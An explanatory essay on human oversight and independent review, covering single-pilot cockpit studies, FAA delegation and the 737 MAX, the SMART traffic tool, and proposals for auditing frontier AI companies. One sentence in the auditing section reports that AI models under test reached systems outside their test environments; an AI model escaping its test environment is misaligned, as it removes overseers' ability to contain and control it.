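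Remote oversight works only if the system can detect when it needs help. If it assigns high confidence to a diversion airport whose runway is closed, it may never raise an alert. Oversight also depends on how many aircraft one person supervises. Suppose a supervisor is responsible for ten aircraft and a storm closes all of their destinations. If each decision takes six minutes and every aircraft must divert within ten minutes, the supervisor can handle only one in time. A staffing plan based on the average number of alerts would not account for many aircraft needing help at once.

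Delegated oversight avoids the queue, but the overseeing system, like any run-time monitor, must not make the same mistakes as the main system. It is also hard to see how delegated oversight could count as human oversight unless a person has approved its limits and someone remains responsible for the result.

### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, which combines most of these problems. EU rules require two pilots on jet airliners, and airlines often carry extra pilots on long flights so that the crew can take turns resting. Under the proposal, called *extended minimum-crew operations*, long flights would need fewer pilots. *Single-pilot operations* would go further, with one pilot for the whole flight.

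EASA commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot in the cockpit could be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on published research, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than a finding that flying with one pilot in the cockpit is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems meant to compensate for the missing pilot, so they could not judge how well those systems would work.

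The study tested periods of 150 minutes, including time for the resting pilot to wake up, recover and receive a briefing. Current rules already allow pilots to nap in their seats, but for no more than 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery.

Recovery takes time because of *sleep inertia*, the grogginess after waking, which can last up to 35 minutes. People are poor judges of when it has passed. Many pilots in the experiments found it hard to wait for a fixed recovery period, especially captains, who felt they should be involved in an emergency. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, but the sample was small, and the pilot who had been resting was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

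The pilot left alone may also fall asleep. In the simulator, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. A second pilot would normally notice. In an older simulation cited by Rutten and colleagues, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew, but on other flights they could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot passed out at a random moment between checks, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, five times the 90 seconds that pilots took in the simulation.

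Even if a monitor matched the 90 seconds and woke the other pilot at once, sleep inertia lasting 35 minutes would leave the aircraft without a fully alert pilot for about 37 minutes. An assistant that only gives advice would not be enough, because neither pilot would be fit to act on it. The automation would need enough authority to keep the aircraft safe by itself. A proposal to fly with one pilot therefore depends on automation that can manage without a pilot for part of some flights.

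A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves much less time. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this was feasible.

A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In the simulator, one pilot dealing with a passenger's medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport. The mistake was found only after the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the facts, options and risks together. This single case cannot show how often lone pilots make such mistakes. Software could cross-check predictable tasks such as fuel calculations, but the researchers judged that current technology could not check every decision.

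Manufacturers expect the lone pilot to wake the other when the workload becomes too high. This is another assumption about how pilots will respond, and it depends on the pilot recognising the problem early. In the medical scenario, pilots who ended the solo period early had a lower workload than those who waited.

Toilet breaks become a safety problem when one pilot is alone at the controls. That pilot would have to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between breaks, less than the 150 minutes tested. If the lone pilot had to leave urgently, the only other pilot might not be fully awake.

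In January 2025, before the final report, EASA moved its target for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). After the study, AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that the agency wanted more research and new technology before recommending any step towards single-pilot airliners. The pilots' federation IFALPA doubts that the risks could ever be reduced enough.

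EASA has shifted its rulemaking towards a "smart cockpit" for two-pilot flights, which would reduce workload and monitor whether the pilots are alert and capable. It will consider reduced crews again only if this equipment proves beneficial in normal service. Two-pilot flights can show how often a monitor gives false alarms and whether it misses drowsiness that a colleague notices, but a case for reduced crews would also need evidence of how a pilot behaves after two hours alone, which those flights cannot provide.

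## Independent review and delegated approval

EASA's researchers could not judge some of the systems proposed for reduced crews because manufacturers had not shared the details. A regulator deciding on an application can insist on the details, but it needs enough engineers to understand them. In January 2026 the FAA's aviation safety organisation had 7,477 employees, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. Their work includes overseeing 1,312 approved manufacturers and the holders of 7,066 air operator certificates. The FAA therefore examines part of a new design itself and authorises other people to approve the rest.

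### Who makes each finding

A manufacturer's *certification plans* describe how it will show compliance. A large airliner project has dozens, each covering a system or a group of requirements. Each plan also specifies who will make the *finding of compliance*, the formal decision that the evidence is good enough. The FAA can *retain* a finding, so that its own engineers decide, or *delegate* it to someone outside the agency who decides on its behalf.

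The FAA uses *issue papers* to deal with design features that the rules did not anticipate and with unfamiliar methods of showing compliance. An issue paper sets out the question, the manufacturer's position, the FAA's position and eventually the conclusion. It brings the right specialists into the discussion early, but only if someone at the FAA realises that the feature is unusual.

The FAA can delegate to individuals, called designees, or to organisations. At the end of 2025 it had 8,452 designees, which is more than the number of its own safety staff, although over 2,000 work in aerospace medicine. A company with an *Organization Designation Authorization* (ODA) runs a unit, usually of its own employees, that makes findings for the FAA. Sixty-three organisations hold an ODA for aircraft certification. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members when it worked on the 737 MAX, and the FAA office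 supervising them had a little over 40 people.

Boeing has had an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) since 2009. Before that, the FAA appointed the Boeing engineers who made findings, and it dealt with them directly. Under the ODA, Boeing selected the engineers and they reported to Boeing's managers.

### Expertise, scale and conflicts of interest

The people who know most about a new flight-control system are usually the ones who designed it, and the FAA would struggle to hire their equals in every speciality. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate committee that doing all certification work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Elwell was defending the existing system, and his estimate exceeds the agency's entire present safety staff, but even a much smaller figure would mean a large expansion. European regulators delegate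 in similar ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (2019).

Delegation can also speed up approval, which may improve safety. In 1997 a White House commission chaired by Vice President Al Gore argued for faster certification so that airlines could get new safety technology sooner. Congress repeatedly told the FAA to streamline its procedures. The last law to do so before the MAX crashes, passed in 2018, also asked for more transparency and accountability.

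Delegation creates a conflict of interest because members of an ODA unit work for a company that wants the aircraft approved. An engineer who refuses to sign a finding may delay deliveries that the company has promised to airlines. Delegation can also weaken the regulator's knowledge. FAA engineers who rarely examine flight controls will find it harder to tell which flight-control findings need closer review, much as pilots who rarely navigate by hand find it harder to catch the computer's mistakes.

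Spot checks can miss the most dangerous errors. Suppose a project has 1,000 delegated findings, five of them wrong, and the FAA re-examines 100 at random. It has a 41 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five, but only a 10 per cent chance of picking the most dangerous one. Choosing the 100 findings that concern the most severe failures would be more sensible. But the manufacturer assigns the severity grades, so the FAA would still pass over a function that the manufacturer had graded too leniently, as Boeing did with MCAS.

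### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. Some increase is normal, because the FAA can hand over routine work once it has agreed on the approach. But the agency then depends on the manufacturer to report changes that make the work less routine.

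Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system already on older 737s. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing employees had discussed in 2013 how calling it a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to keep the name MCAS for internal use, and a member of Boeing's ODA unit agreed.

The inspector general reported that when Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it did not submit certification documents describing the change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. The FAA staff who decided how much training pilots would need did not know either, and they had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible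 for training.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of international regulators, concluded that the FAA would probably have required an issue paper if its technical staff had fully understood MCAS. The panel also heard of undue pressure on members of Boeing's ODA unit. If the FAA had made the compliance finding itself instead of delegating it, that would have solved only the second problem, because an FAA engineer working from the same incomplete description might well have reached the same conclusion as Boeing's engineer.

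Keeping a decision within the FAA instead of delegating it does not guarantee independence either. The House committee described a dispute over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from fragments of a burst engine. FAA specialists wanted more protection, but FAA managers sided with Boeing, even though they were public employees with full authority to refuse.

By contrast, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures for the MAX. These findings and the other criticisms can both be true, because the procedures allowed the FAA to approve the aircraft without the relevant engineers knowing what MCAS could do.

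### The 2020 law and Boeing's present authority

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act also changed how the FAA delegates approval. The FAA must now approve the people whom a manufacturer selects for its ODA unit, and managers who interfere with the unit's work risk civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems like MCAS. The FAA must also review the human-factors assumptions behind a critical design feature before delegating findings on it.

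These changes address both the pressure on unit members and the missing information, but they took years to reach everyday practice. The FAA's 2026 plan lists a revised order on ODA procedures among the past fiscal year's achievements. The order formally implements the provisions on unit members and interference. The agency has also added engineers to oversee ODAs.

The law set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere but had not removed the opportunities for retaliation. It also found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced.

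A month earlier, a panel covering an unused door opening had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. This was a production error, so better review of the design would not have prevented it. In October 2024 the inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective. The FAA has since drafted changes to its order on overseeing manufacturers and, according to its 2026 plan, is testing them before final publication.

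Boeing has kept its ODA throughout, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed it for three years. Separately, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of these certificates, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. The FAA can compare the defects found in each, and if Boeing's unit consistently finds fewer in its weeks, it may be missing some.

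### SMART and the FAA's double role

The FAA also runs air traffic control, which makes it both a regulator and a large user of safety-related technology. Britain and Canada give these jobs to separate organisations. In 1996, Congress removed a different conflict of interest by ending the FAA's duty to promote aviation and making safety its top priority, but it left air traffic control with the agency.

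This double role became controversial in 2026 with the SMART platform (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the results and send scheduling recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to individual facilities. Local managers decide whether to act on them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

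Air Space Intelligence developed SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract. The FAA began using it around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. More than two dozen members of Congress soon asked the agency to pause its use. They said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). They also asked who had approved the launch, whether anyone had skipped the usual safety reviews, and what standard SMART would have to meet before the FAA used it nationwide.

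The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation, but on 10 November, 50 days after the launch, it announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic across the country. The FAA did not answer the questions about testing and training in its announcement. Two weeks later, a group of House Democrats called the expansion sudden and the system largely untested, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. They also cited reports of possible retaliation against FAA staff who had questioned the safety of such a fast rollout. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers.

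Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers are in charge. His point is reasonable as far as the severity of a single error is concerned, because SMART does not steer aircraft and several people can reject a recommendation before it affects a flight. But a poor forecast could still direct too much traffic into one area and overload the controllers there, and people under pressure may accept a recommendation without checking it. The FAA has announced results only on efficiency. SMART helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Those figures do not measure controllers' workload or how often the forecasts were wrong.

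The lawmakers also mentioned a nationwide halt to departures on 13 November, which lasted almost five hours. The halt is a good reason to ask what happens when SMART itself fails, but it is not evidence against SMART, because a telecommunications fault caused it.

A manufacturer that answered the FAA's questions this way would not get its certificate. With SMART, the agency that wanted the system also decided whether the evidence was sufficient, and Congress could only ask for a pause. The FAA may soon use AI to review other people's products too. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in November that the agency was exploring AI for certifying new kinds of aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). This could relieve the shortage of engineers, but the FAA would still need people who could tell when the AI's assessment was wrong.

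### Outside auditors for AI companies

Companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", AI models have no equivalent of the FAA to satisfy before a release. Outside groups test some models, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these assessments rely on public information and products. When a company gives outsiders more access, it usually negotiates a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish.

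Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which independent experts check a company's safety and security claims using confidential information. The auditors would look at the whole company, including how it uses models internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety. The proposal has four *AI Assurance Levels*:

- Level 1 matches the best of current practice, and the authors recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
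- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. It is the near-term goal for the leading companies.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Level 4 is a very high standard. The FAA had legal powers, its own test pilots and years of access to Boeing, and it was still deceived about MCAS.

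Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and more auditing could bring those organisations more work. But the proposal also includes controls on auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from an AI company. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

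The US government has taken a looser approach. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It calls for controls on each company's models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to ensure the company fixes any problems. The internal team resembles an ODA unit, except that it does not act for a regulator. The accord creates no legal requirements, so it provides no penalty for a manager who pressures the team.

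In December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against, and the companies will have written those standards themselves. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the audits have no deadline.

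| | FAA specialists | ODA unit members | Auditors proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Auditors under the 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can require evidence of compliance | Work inside the company | Confidential records, model internals and staff interviews, depending on the level | No legal right to information |
| Independence | Public employees | Paid by the manufacturer, approved by the FAA | Financial disclosure and limits on changing sides | Hired by the company |
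| Competence | Broad experience, but few people for each project | Detailed knowledge of the product | Accreditation and teams with several specialities | No legally required qualifications |
| Power to stop a release | Can refuse certification | Can refuse to make a finding | No direct power | No legal power |

A well-run AI audit could come close to aviation practice in access and competence. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers under strict contracts, and some outside evaluators know a great deal about how models fail. Independence is harder to achieve when the company pays its auditors. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways of paying them, but judging by ODA units, the source of the money is only part of the problem. It also matters who can remove the reviewers and whether someone outside the company will hear their objections.

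Neither kind of AI auditor could stop a release directly. An unfavourable report might still stop one if customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of some government purchases. Under the accord, the auditor can influence a release mainly through the board committee, whose members are directors of the company that wants to release the model.

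Even a legal power over releases would not cover the harm an AI model can cause before its release. An airliner poses little danger to the public until it flies, and the FAA controls test flights. But Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which AI models under test reached systems outside their test environments. Auditors would need to review a model before the company tested it or used it internally, and someone would need the authority to stop that work. Auditors would also have to return often, because a company can change a model or the software around it within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

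## How professions judge the same risk differently

Experts with the same facts and no conflict of interest still disagree about risk because each profession sees a different part of an aircraft's life. A company's own engineers may also judge a product more leniently than an outside auditor would, because their employer wants to release it.

### One warning light, eight jobs

Suppose a badly designed connector in a new airliner makes the low-oil-pressure warning light come on falsely once in every 500 flights. An airline pilot who makes 40 flights a month would see the false warning about once a year. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would see it about twice a day. A test pilot who makes 100 flights in the aircraft has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it.

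| Profession | What they notice | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Design engineers | The connector's failure rate and its effect on other systems | What else the crew may be dealing with when the light comes on |
| Test pilots | Whether a prepared pilot can handle the warning | How a surprised or tired pilot reacts |
| Line pilots | That colleagues have begun to ignore the light | Rare failures that nobody they know has met |
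| Controllers | Aircraft turning back and disrupting other traffic | What is happening in the cockpit |
| Maintainers | That the connector is hard to reach and corrodes | Symptoms that appear only in flight |
| Human-factors specialists | Why false alarms make crews slower to respond to real ones | The engineering cost of changing the design |
| Managers | Delays, costs and competing demands for money | Problems that nobody reports to them |
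| Regulators | Similar faults in other manufacturers' aircraft | Whatever the manufacturer leaves out of its documents |

The example is invented, and a good specialist can overcome these tendencies, but real accidents fit the pattern. At Überlingen, the controller could not see the instructions that TCAS had given the two crews. Before the Lion Air crash, the previous crew had not mentioned the continuous stick shaker in the log that the mechanics worked from.

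### Work as imagined and work as done

People who write maintenance procedures usually picture a mechanic with the right tools, good light and enough time, but the mechanic may be working at night in the rain with passengers already boarding. *Differences in Risk Perception Factors and Behaviours* (Chionis and Karanikas, 2018) cites earlier research that links departures from procedures to rules that are unclear or do not fit the job. A shortcut may therefore reveal a fault in the procedure, but it may also be dangerous. A manager who discovers one needs to find out why people take it before deciding whether to change the rule or enforce it.

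Pilot fatigue shows how much actual work can differ from imagined work. A pilot who is too tired to fly is supposed to say so, and the airline is supposed to find a replacement. *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a survey that the European Cockpit Association commissioned in August and September 2026, in which 24.2 per cent of respondents said they usually flew without reporting it when fatigue made them unfit for duty. About 69 per cent had some concern about refusing to extend a duty period. Airline planners who look only at fatigue reports could therefore conclude that an exhausting schedule works well.

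The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of respondents had briefly fallen asleep on duty in the previous month. About 7,200 pilots answered, but the poll was voluntary and tired pilots had more reason to respond, a bias that a large sample does not correct. A pilots' association also paid for the poll. The results are good evidence that many pilots fly tired without telling their airlines, though the exact percentage is unreliable.

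Managers may also be more confident in their company's safety management than the people who handle it for them. The aviation consultancy Baines Simmons asked 35 accountable managers (chief executives and others who answer to the regulator for their companies) and 15 safety managers how confident they were in their safety management systems. The accountable managers' confidence averaged 79 per cent and the safety managers' 61 per cent, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Study: Opinions on Safety Performance Differ Within Companies* (2017).

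Baines Simmons suggested that middle managers whose targets favour production make safety look better to their superiors than it is. Even if each of three layers of management passes on 80 per cent of the hazards it hears about, the chief executive learns of only 51 of every 100 that staff report. However, the survey was small and measured confidence, not safety, so it cannot show which group was right. Safety managers may have been too pessimistic because they spend their days looking for problems.

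### Training and experience

Members of the same profession also disagree. For *Pilots' training backgrounds affecting the attribution of event causal factors* (2025), Chan, Li and Braithwaite asked 121 pilots to classify the same set of accident causes. An airline had sponsored some of the pilots from the start, others had paid for their own training, and the rest had learned in the military.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System sorts the causes of accidents into four levels. Suppose a tired pilot lands too fast. The landing is an unsafe act, and the tiredness is a precondition for it. The supervisor's approval of the pilot's schedule belongs at the third level, and the airline's decision to employ too few pilots belongs at the fourth. The choice of level affects the remedy, because an airline that sees mainly an unsafe act will probably retrain the pilot, while one that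 sees a staffing problem may hire more people.

The groups differed significantly in how often they attributed causes to supervisors and the organisation. In AFM.aero's *Safety and Human Factors Researcher Publishes Research Highlighting Training Background Influence* (2025), Chan, an airline captain, said that pilots whose personal safety culture matched their organisation's, as is typical of airline cadets, identified preconditions more precisely and blamed the organisation or its supervisors less directly. The cadets may have understood their airline better or been slower to see its faults. Comparing the groups' answers cannot show which, because agreeing with one group does not prove that an answer is accurate.

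An earlier Cranfield University study, *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* (2023), used the same system with pilots from one large international airline. In the 144 valid responses, pilots with at least 10,000 flying hours were more likely to attribute failures to high-level causes. The researchers recruited pilots through union membership lists, so the sample may not represent even that airline's pilots. Still, an airline that has only senior captains analyse its incidents will probably identify different causes, and so different remedies, than one that also asks junior copilots.

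Experience also affects how maintenance workers see risk. Chionis and Karanikas surveyed 35 licensed aircraft engineers and technicians and 35 trainees. Each person rated eight minor incidents, such as a brief brake failure while parking, on 11 factors that affect how people perceive risk. The professionals gave significantly higher ratings to four factors: the chance of the incident happening again, fatigue, self-confidence and the chance of injury. The median rating for fatigue was 5 out of 7 among professionals and 3 among trainees, according to the tables in *Differences in Risk Perception Factors and Behaviours*.

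The groups also differed in three of five imagined situations. After making a mistake, 31 of the 35 professionals said they would immediately ask a colleague for help rather than tell nobody, but fewer than half of the trainees said the same. These are answers to a questionnaire, and people may behave differently when their job is at stake.

The researchers recruited participants by asking contacts to pass on the survey, and they warn that the results cannot be generalised. With 11 comparisons and the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one false difference in every two such studies. The four differences found here therefore suggest a real pattern within this sample, but they cannot show how common it is elsewhere.

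Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, found that expert helicopter pilots ranked risks more accurately than candidates did, judged by how often the events occurred. According to Chionis and Karanikas, the experts in that study also rated risks lower overall. Experts may therefore know which of two dangers is more common but still underestimate both.

### What people reject when they reject AI

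EASA asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the answers of 231 people who worked with AI or were affected by it. They rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7, and the overall average was 4.4. Of the 231, 171 (74 per cent) gave at least one use an acceptance score of 3 or lower, although the report describes this group as two-thirds of respondents.

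Even with that figure, most respondents could have accepted most of the eight uses. If everyone had an independent one-in-six chance of rejecting each use, about 77 per cent would reject at least one. The true rejection rate for each use may have been higher than one in six, because the answers to different questions were probably related.

Respondents were least positive about an AI system that would take over a controller's work and leave the controller out of practice. The second least popular use was monitoring pilots' bodies to measure their workload. Respondents were most positive about using AI to assign airlines to airport terminals. When Berlenga sorted the reasons for rejection, 30 per cent concerned the AI system itself, 28 per cent its harmful effects on people, and 11 per cent the use of their data. Only 6 per cent were specifically about a threat to aviation safety, although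 doubts about the system's performance also concern safety.

A safety engineer and a controller could therefore agree that a system will prevent collisions but disagree about whether to install it, because the controller is also judging the risks to career and privacy, and more test flights would not resolve those concerns.

The survey reached people mainly through EASA's AI community and online channels. About 77 per cent of respondents were senior professionals, 76 per cent worked directly with AI, and 17 per cent worked for national aviation authorities. This sample cannot represent aviation workers as a whole, and its members may know more about AI than most of them.

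### Choosing pilots for a test

A manufacturer that wants to predict how ordinary crews will respond needs to include them in its tests. After the 737 MAX crashes, a government committee recommended using trained pilots who resemble the eventual users. Regulators had already asked for a representative set of pilots but gave little detail on how to choose them. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), also called Publication 23, offers voluntary guidance on this.

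It distinguishes *evaluations*, which may use an unfinished mock-up and usually take place without a regulator present, from *tests*, which require equipment that matches the final design. Different pilots suit each:

| Pilots | Usual work | Role in development | Role in certification tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development test pilots | Fly experimental aircraft | Help shape the design and check assumptions about other pilots | Help write scenarios and deal with the regulator |
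| Production test pilots | Check new aircraft from the factory | Try designs that are new to them | May stand in for airline pilots, preferably if they have been one |
| Customer support pilots | Deliver aircraft and help customers | Explain what customers need | May take part if airline pilots are unavailable |
| Line pilots | Fly for airlines | Check usability and assumptions about service | First choice as participants |
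| Regulators' pilots and designees | Judge compliance | Learn the design and identify problems early | Check the scenarios and participants, and approve the data |

Manufacturers also employ corporate, technical and training pilots, who can represent users in some tests. For a training aircraft, GAMA recommends flight instructors.

GAMA's suggested order of pilots puts development test pilots first for development and last for certification tests. They are good at finding faults because they know many aircraft, have usually attended a test-pilot school, and can explain a problem to engineers. These strengths make them poor substitutes for line pilots. A test pilot who has spent two years with a new display, or helped write the scenario, already knows where to look or what will fail. GAMA therefore says that a test pilot who worked on the design or the test plan should not take part as a subject.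 Boeing's MCAS simulator tests show the danger of leaving out what an airline crew would face.

The manufacturer chooses participants by the characteristics that matter for the question being tested. A test of whether pilots can reach a switch should include pilots close to the shortest and tallest heights the design must accommodate, which are 5 feet 2 inches and 6 feet 3 inches for airliners. Language matters more when testing whether pilots understand a label, and GAMA suggests including pilots from at least two or three different backgrounds where practicable.

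The group should include both captains and first officers, some with close to the minimum hours for the aircraft and some with more than 3,000. GAMA recommends taking both members of a crew from the same airline, so that differences between airlines' procedures are not mistaken for design faults. All participants need training on the equipment, but it must not hint at which failure they will face.

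GAMA recommends testing with three to five crews, and more than three for new, complex or highly integrated features. If the test concerns only one pilot's response and the regulator agrees, a briefed "confederate" can play the other pilot in each session and keep the scenario on course.

Five crews can reveal unexpected mistakes but provide very little evidence about how often those mistakes happen. If none of five crews fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With three crews, it could be as high as 63 per cent. Choosing the crews carefully makes the sample more relevant but doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

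Line pilots have limitations too. Repeated emergencies can tire them, reduce their confidence, or teach them a response that would be wrong in the aircraft they normally fly. They may also ask for something the rules do not allow, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the design. Cost and confidentiality make them hard to recruit, so GAMA accepts test pilots with substantial airline experience as possible substitutes. This is reasonable for a small change to a familiar display, but riskier when the test depends on how today's crews behave, because a pilot who left the airlines ten years ago had different training and equipment.

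### The dispute over reduced crews

Groups can draw different conclusions from the same research, as in the dispute over whether one pilot can fly alone while the other sleeps. Manufacturers want to show that new equipment could make this safe. EASA's criterion, according to its project summary, is safety "at least equivalent to current multi-crew operations". Its researchers found that nobody could yet demonstrate that level of safety.

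EASA limited that conclusion to current cockpit designs and the scope of its research. The European Cockpit Association said the finding "could not be clearer", according to FLYER. In a statement published in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the pilots' federation IFALPA said the finding validated pilots' concerns but was "not a final verdict". AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research. All of these responses are consistent with the finding, since pilots can say that the case for change has failed so far while Airbus tries to develop a cockpit that was not available to EASA's researchers.

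In December 2026, unions representing cabin crew, controllers, engineers and ground staff joined the pilots' campaign. *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), calls reduced crews "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". The ITF also released a film in which union leaders describe flights that a second pilot saved. Such accounts are strong evidence that a second pilot can prevent a disaster, but estimating how often one does would also require counting the flights on which the second pilot noticed nothing or stayed silent.

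In *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making*, Becker (2024) studied serious events from 2000 to 2020 and found that most occurred with the captain flying and the copilot monitoring. His surveys suggested that status differences still discourage copilots from intervening, and that pilots generally are reluctant to take control from a colleague. A manufacturer might cite this to argue that a second pilot is a less reliable safeguard than unions claim. A union could answer that it is better to make intervening easier than to remove the only person on board who could do it.

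The survey of tired pilots can also support either side. If pilots often fall asleep by accident, the second pilot is an important protection. But a manufacturer could argue that it is better for pilots to sleep properly in a bunk than to nod off at the controls.

Manufacturers would like to sell aircraft that need smaller crews, and unions represent people whose jobs are at risk, so both sides have a financial interest. But they disagree mainly about the burden of proof. EASA requires supporters of smaller crews to show that the change is as safe as present practice, which protects passengers from an untested arrangement but can delay an improvement. Unions go further and want to keep two pilots at the controls of every passenger flight.

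### Using disagreement in a decision

A mixed group is useful mainly because its members miss different problems. Suppose that five engineers review a design, that each finds half of all the problems, and that engineers cannot see 20 per cent of them. Together they will miss about 21 per cent, even if they work independently. A sixth engineer would barely reduce that share, but a line pilot who also finds half of the problems, including half of those that engineers cannot see, would reduce it to about 10 per cent.

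The pilot has to join early enough to influence the design. Moving a switch during early design may mean changing a drawing, but after certification testing it may mean new parts, new manuals and another test. For this reason, GAMA recommends involving line pilots as early as practical, although they come last in its example order for development. Respondents to EASA's survey also wanted the agency to talk to operational teams early.

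Specialists should write down their judgements separately before they meet. If the most senior person speaks first, others may adjust their views, and the group will appear to agree more than it does. Each specialist should also give reasons, because an average can hide the most useful information. If three people grade a failure as major and one as hazardous, the group should find out what the fourth person knows or assumes.

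Many disagreements turn out to be about facts. If an engineer assumes that crews will respond in four seconds and a pilot thinks they will take 20, the manufacturer can measure the response time in a simulator. Other disagreements are about values, such as how much extra risk a cheaper flight would justify, and simulator tests can't settle them.

When disagreement remains, the objector should record their reason, the outcome they fear and the evidence that would change their mind. The decision-maker should have to answer in writing. Boeing recorded a worrying 2012 simulator result in six internal documents, so recording a concern is not enough if nobody has to respond to it. People will also hold back objections if they fear punishment.

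An independent evaluator should be able to choose the scenarios and see the raw results. But evaluators from the same profession as the designers may share the designers' assumptions, so even independent evaluations need different kinds of expertise.

Finally, everyone needs to know who decides. In GAMA's scheme, line pilots supply evidence, the manufacturer remains responsible for the design, and the regulator approves the test data and determines whether the design complies. Clear authority keeps arguments from dragging on, but it does not guarantee a good decision. In the dispute over the MAX's rudder cables, FAA managers used their authority to overrule their specialists.

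There is little direct evidence on how much these practices improve safety. *Safety Risk Attitudes in Commercial Aviation* (Short, Tchouamou Njoya and Hubbard, 2019) argues that risk assessment is inherently subjective and that there is limited evidence on the effect of managing people's attitudes to risk. The case for recording and testing disagreements therefore rests mostly on past failures and on how little effort these steps take.

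### Developers, evaluators, nurses and patients

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, which nurses will approve. The developers know how well the model scores on average. Independent evaluators know which unusual messages make it fail. Nurses know that "a bit short of breath" can be an emergency after an operation, and that they might have only 30 seconds to check each draft. Patients know what they leave out of their messages and which replies they would misunderstand.

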